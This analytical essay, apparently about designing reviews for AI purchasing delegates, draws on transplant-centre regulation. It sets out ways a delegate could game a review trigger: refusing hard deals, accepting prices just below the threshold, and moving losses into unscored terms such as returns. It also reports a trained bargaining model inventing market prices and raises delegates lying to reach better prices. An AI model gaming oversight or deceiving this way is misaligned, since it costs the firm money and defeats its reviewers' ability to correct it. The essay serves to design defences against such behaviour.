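Centres with poor evaluations performed fewer transplants afterwards, although few closed. One study that Akin and Heumann cite argues that this reduced access to transplants without a corresponding improvement in survival. Another found that some centres improved under CMS oversight, partly by being selective about patients, but could not identify how the reviews had improved care. Healio's *We need to make policy changes to improve transplant rate* (2021), an opinion article, likewise attributes centres' wariness of risky organs and patients to the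 demanding standards for one-year survival.

CMS ended the regime in 2019 because of these side effects, its cost and its failure to give centres feedback they could act on. Purchasing firms would repeat that last failure if their reviewers told a supplier only that its prices were bad. The supplier would then have to work out the remedy itself, and the easiest one may be to avoid hard deals.

The transplant regime was an extreme case of outcome-based oversight, but other parts of health care have had similar problems. Schold, Buccini and colleagues report that quality oversight has had significant benefits and unintended consequences.

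### Why weak centres select patients and strong ones coast

Akin and Heumann built a model to find the best flagging policy when centres can respond in this way. A centre can raise its survival rate by investing in care, which costs money, or by removing its sickest patients, which loses revenue. Centres also differ in ways the regulator cannot see, such as how easily they can recruit surgeons. The survival rate is

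S = θ × average of ŝ(φ, I) over patients with φ above r

θ is the centre's hidden quality, I is its investment, and φ is a patient's health on a scale from 0 to 1. The centre removes every patient with φ below r. The function ŝ rises with both the patient's health and the centre's investment. The regulator sees only S and chooses the probability of a flag at each survival rate. A flag lowers the payoffs of both the centre and the regulator.

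Suppose 100 patients at a transplant centre have survival chances spread evenly between 60% and 100%. If the centre operates on all of them, 80 survive. If it excludes the sickest quarter, its survival rate rises to 85%, but it performs only 75 operations, about 64 patients survive them, and the other 25 remain on dialysis. If life on dialysis counts half as much as a successful transplant, the total benefit falls from 80 to about 76 even though the official survival rate improves.

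The first main result is that the best policy never flags centres above a certain quality. Suppose the top centre could reach 96% survival and a slightly weaker one could reach 95%. To reward the extra point, the regulator has to put centres at 95% at some risk of a flag. Centres at 94% must face a higher risk, and so on down the scale. A few top centres would invest a little more, but the regulator would flag nearly all the others more often. Akin and Heumann note that about 40% of real centres had no chance of a flag between 2007 and 2015.

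The second result is that even the best policy leaves some harm. A regulator who knew each centre's quality, but still could not see its investment or which patients it removes, would set less demanding targets for the weakest centres and more demanding ones for the strongest. Without that knowledge, the best policy leads the weakest centres to remove too many patients and the strongest to invest too little. The regulator accepts both distortions because bringing the targets closer together reduces the need for costly flags.

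These results concern the two ends of the quality range, and the model does not give the size of the distortions. When flags are very burdensome for the regulator, it uses few of them and more centres can coast. The outcome is closer to the ideal when flags are very burdensome for centres. The medical studies fit the predicted pattern. Weak centres became more selective, while strong ones changed neither their selection nor their practices.

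A purchasing firm should expect milder versions of both problems because it has some advantages over this regulator. In the model, flags only discipline centres, whereas a firm can use a process review to find and fix a fault. A firm can also write penalties into a contract and keep a list of every purchase it requested, while the regulator cannot impose fines or see which patients a centre has removed for strategic reasons. A strong supplier whose delegate rarely sets off the trigger would still have little reason to improve the delegate.

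### How a delegate could avoid the trigger

The transplant findings suggest three ways a delegate could avoid reviews without negotiating any better. These are predictions, not findings from deployed systems.

A delegate could avoid review by refusing hard deals. After the factory fire, buying the chairs at $116 scores −2 and triggers a review, while walking away produces no score. But the firm would have paid up to $120, so walking away loses it $4 a chair, or $800 on the order.

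A delegate could also accept prices just inside the threshold. With an expected price of $100, a standard deviation of $8 and a threshold of −1.25, a price below $110 would not trigger a review. A delegate that accepted $109 every time would cost the firm $1,800 more than expected on each 200-chair order. A seller that discovered the threshold could ask for $109.

This is easier for a delegate than for the agent in the usual theory, who chooses how hard to work before luck affects the result. A delegate sees the final price before accepting it. If it also knows the baseline, it can calculate the outcome score in time to change it.

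The firm can look for an unusually large number of deals just above the threshold. In the purchasing example, about 124 of the 1,000 monthly deals should score between −1.25 and −0.75, and that count has a standard deviation of about 10. If 170 deals scored in that range, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Finally, the delegate could move the loss into terms that the score leaves out. Suppose the seller cuts its price from $116 to $108 a chair in exchange for refusing all returns. The outcome score improves from −2 to −1, enough to avoid a review. But if the right to return a chair is worth $10 to the firm, the new deal is $2 a chair worse for the firm.

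### What training on a score can change

Training can produce this sort of behaviour without anyone intending it. Hua and colleagues trained their small bargaining model with a method they call SocialRL, which rewarded only the final result of each negotiation.

Training changed the model's strategy greatly. As a buyer in the second-hand goods task, the untrained model opened below its target price only 3% of the time. Imitating examples raised this to 71%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 78%. In one case with a listing price of $275 and a target of $209, the untrained model opened at $209 and eventually paid $275. The trained model opened at $150, rejected an offer of $250 and paid $190.

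In the calendar task, the model refused more often after training. Hua and colleagues had no exact record from before calendar training, so they substituted a version trained on the marketplace. That version arranged a meeting in 92% of negotiations, but 63% of all negotiations had no value under the scoring rule. After calendar training, these figures fell to 74% and 35%.

The rule gives zero both for failing to agree and for accepting the user's worst slot. The figures therefore imply that about 55% of negotiations originally ended at the worst slot, compared with about 9% after training. Failures to agree rose from 8% to 26%. Whether the overall change is an improvement depends on the meeting. Someone who only wants to avoid an early start may be pleased, but someone who needs to see a client this week would rather have the worst slot than none. The score treated these users alike, so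 training did not reward the model for distinguishing between them.

Training on one task could also worsen performance on others. After calendar training, the model's average score fell from 0.479 to 0.311 in a job-contract negotiation and from 0.318 to 0.167 in the second-hand goods task. A supplier that trains a delegate to improve one customer's scores should therefore retest it on other kinds of deal.

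SocialRL shows that a score can change how a model opens, concedes and refuses. It did not involve a trigger or an audit, so it does not show that delegates game thresholds. Its messages about second-hand goods also included invented market prices, a harm that the score did not measure.

If a supplier trained a delegate on a customer's reviews and rewarded it only for avoiding a flag, prices of $90 and $109 for the chairs would earn the same reward. The delegate would then have no reason to prefer the lower price. Rewarding the full outcome score would avoid this but could encourage the delegate to lie for a better price, so the supplier should base the reward on the reviewers' verdicts too.

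### Judging results, process or both

Experiments with people offer some guidance on how to combine the two. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people gave probability estimates on 137 questions about world events. Participants could update their estimates at any time until each question closed.

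All participants took the same 90-minute training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three forms of accountability. They evaluated the outcome group only on its accuracy. They scored the process group on how well it followed the training, and bad luck on a question could not lower these scores. For the hybrid group, they weighted both equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts before scoring them.

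| Accountability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, and its advantage over process accountability grew over time. But people judged on process were better at sharing knowledge that improved other people's forecasts. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, though that comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited these participants differently and did not train them.

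Process scores may have done worse because they measured the wrong things. Half of each score came from other forecasters' ratings of the person's explanations, and half from counts of behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as the number of links in an explanation. Forecasters could add links without improving their forecasts. The researchers withheld the exact formula from participants, which presumably made such padding harder. A reviewer who gives a delegate credit for the number of quotes it collected could reward similar padding.

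The advantage of outcome accountability may not carry over to negotiation. Under the Brier rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, whereas a delegate can improve a price score by lying or giving up other valuable terms. The benefit of accountability also depends on the task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by one of the tournament's researchers, found that accountability generally did not improve judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse.

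A hybrid of outcome and process terms seems the best starting point for a supplier's contract. The outcome part gives a good supplier a reason to keep improving after the reviews stop finding faults, while the process part penalizes deception even when the price is excellent. This is an extrapolation from human forecasters, and a firm could test it by offering different terms to two suppliers.

### Remedies and what they cost

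The contract should base penalties on the reviewer's verdict, not on the flag. Most flagged deals are sound, so a supplier that pays for every flag has a strong reason to avoid difficult purchases. If it pays only for confirmed faults, it owes no penalty for a difficult purchase that the delegate handles well. But the firm has to expect more disputes over verdicts and may need an outside reviewer to settle them.

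Keeping the threshold secret is easy but unlikely to work for long. A supplier that can calculate the scores and learns which deals were reviewed can find the score at which reviews stop. With 1,000 purchases a month, it could locate the threshold to within about a hundredth of a standard deviation, or 8 cents a chair, after one month. Hiding the baseline as well would make this harder, but then honest suppliers wouldn't know what the firm considers a bad deal.

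Random selection near the threshold is harder to exploit. Akin and Heumann describe a proposal to sort transplant centres into four tiers. Regulators would always review the lowest tier, never review the highest, and review the two middle tiers with probabilities of 10% and 50%. They argue that randomness can encourage investment without widespread patient selection, although it would sometimes flag good centres.

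The purchasing firm could adapt this by reviewing all deals below −2, half of those between −2 and −1.25, and a tenth of those between −1.25 and −0.5. If nobody adapted to either rule, the firm would make about 104 reviews a month and catch 24 failures, for a net benefit of about $2,700. The fixed threshold yields $3,380, so the tiers cost nearly $700 a month in lost detection. Preventing a single 200-chair order at $109 would recover that loss. A delegate could still safely pay up to $104, so the tiers reduce the problem but don't remove it.

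Random audits of all unflagged deals cover that gap and can also catch lies that improve the price. If the firm audits 50 of its 870 unflagged deals each month, a faulty deal among them has a 5.7% chance of review. If the supplier saves $2 a deal by using a cheaper model that skips the second quote, a penalty of about $35 for each confirmed fault would make this unprofitable on unflagged deals, provided that reviewers always recognise the fault. The audits are worthwhile as a deterrent only if the damage they prevent exceeds their net cost of about $770 a month.

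The transplant system offers a precedent for counting refused deals. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees American transplant programmes alongside CMS, had also relied on a single measure. Its *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (2021) explains that this was the survival of patients and transplanted organs one year after surgery. The revised rules, described in a later OPTN notice, add criteria for how often a programme accepts the organs it is offered and for deaths before transplant. A programme that protects its survival rate by refusing organs would then look worse on another measure.

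A firm can do something similar by giving each refused purchase the score it would have had at the principal's limit. For the chairs, a refusal would count as a purchase at $120 and score −2.5. Buying at $116 would score −2, so refusing would no longer look better. But every refusal would then set off the trigger, even correctly rejecting a $125 offer. If 50 purchases a month ended in refusal, reviewing them all would cost $1,000. The firm could review a random sample instead, but it should never penalise a refusal until a reviewer has checked the seller's offer. Otherwise the delegate may learn to accept deals it should reject.
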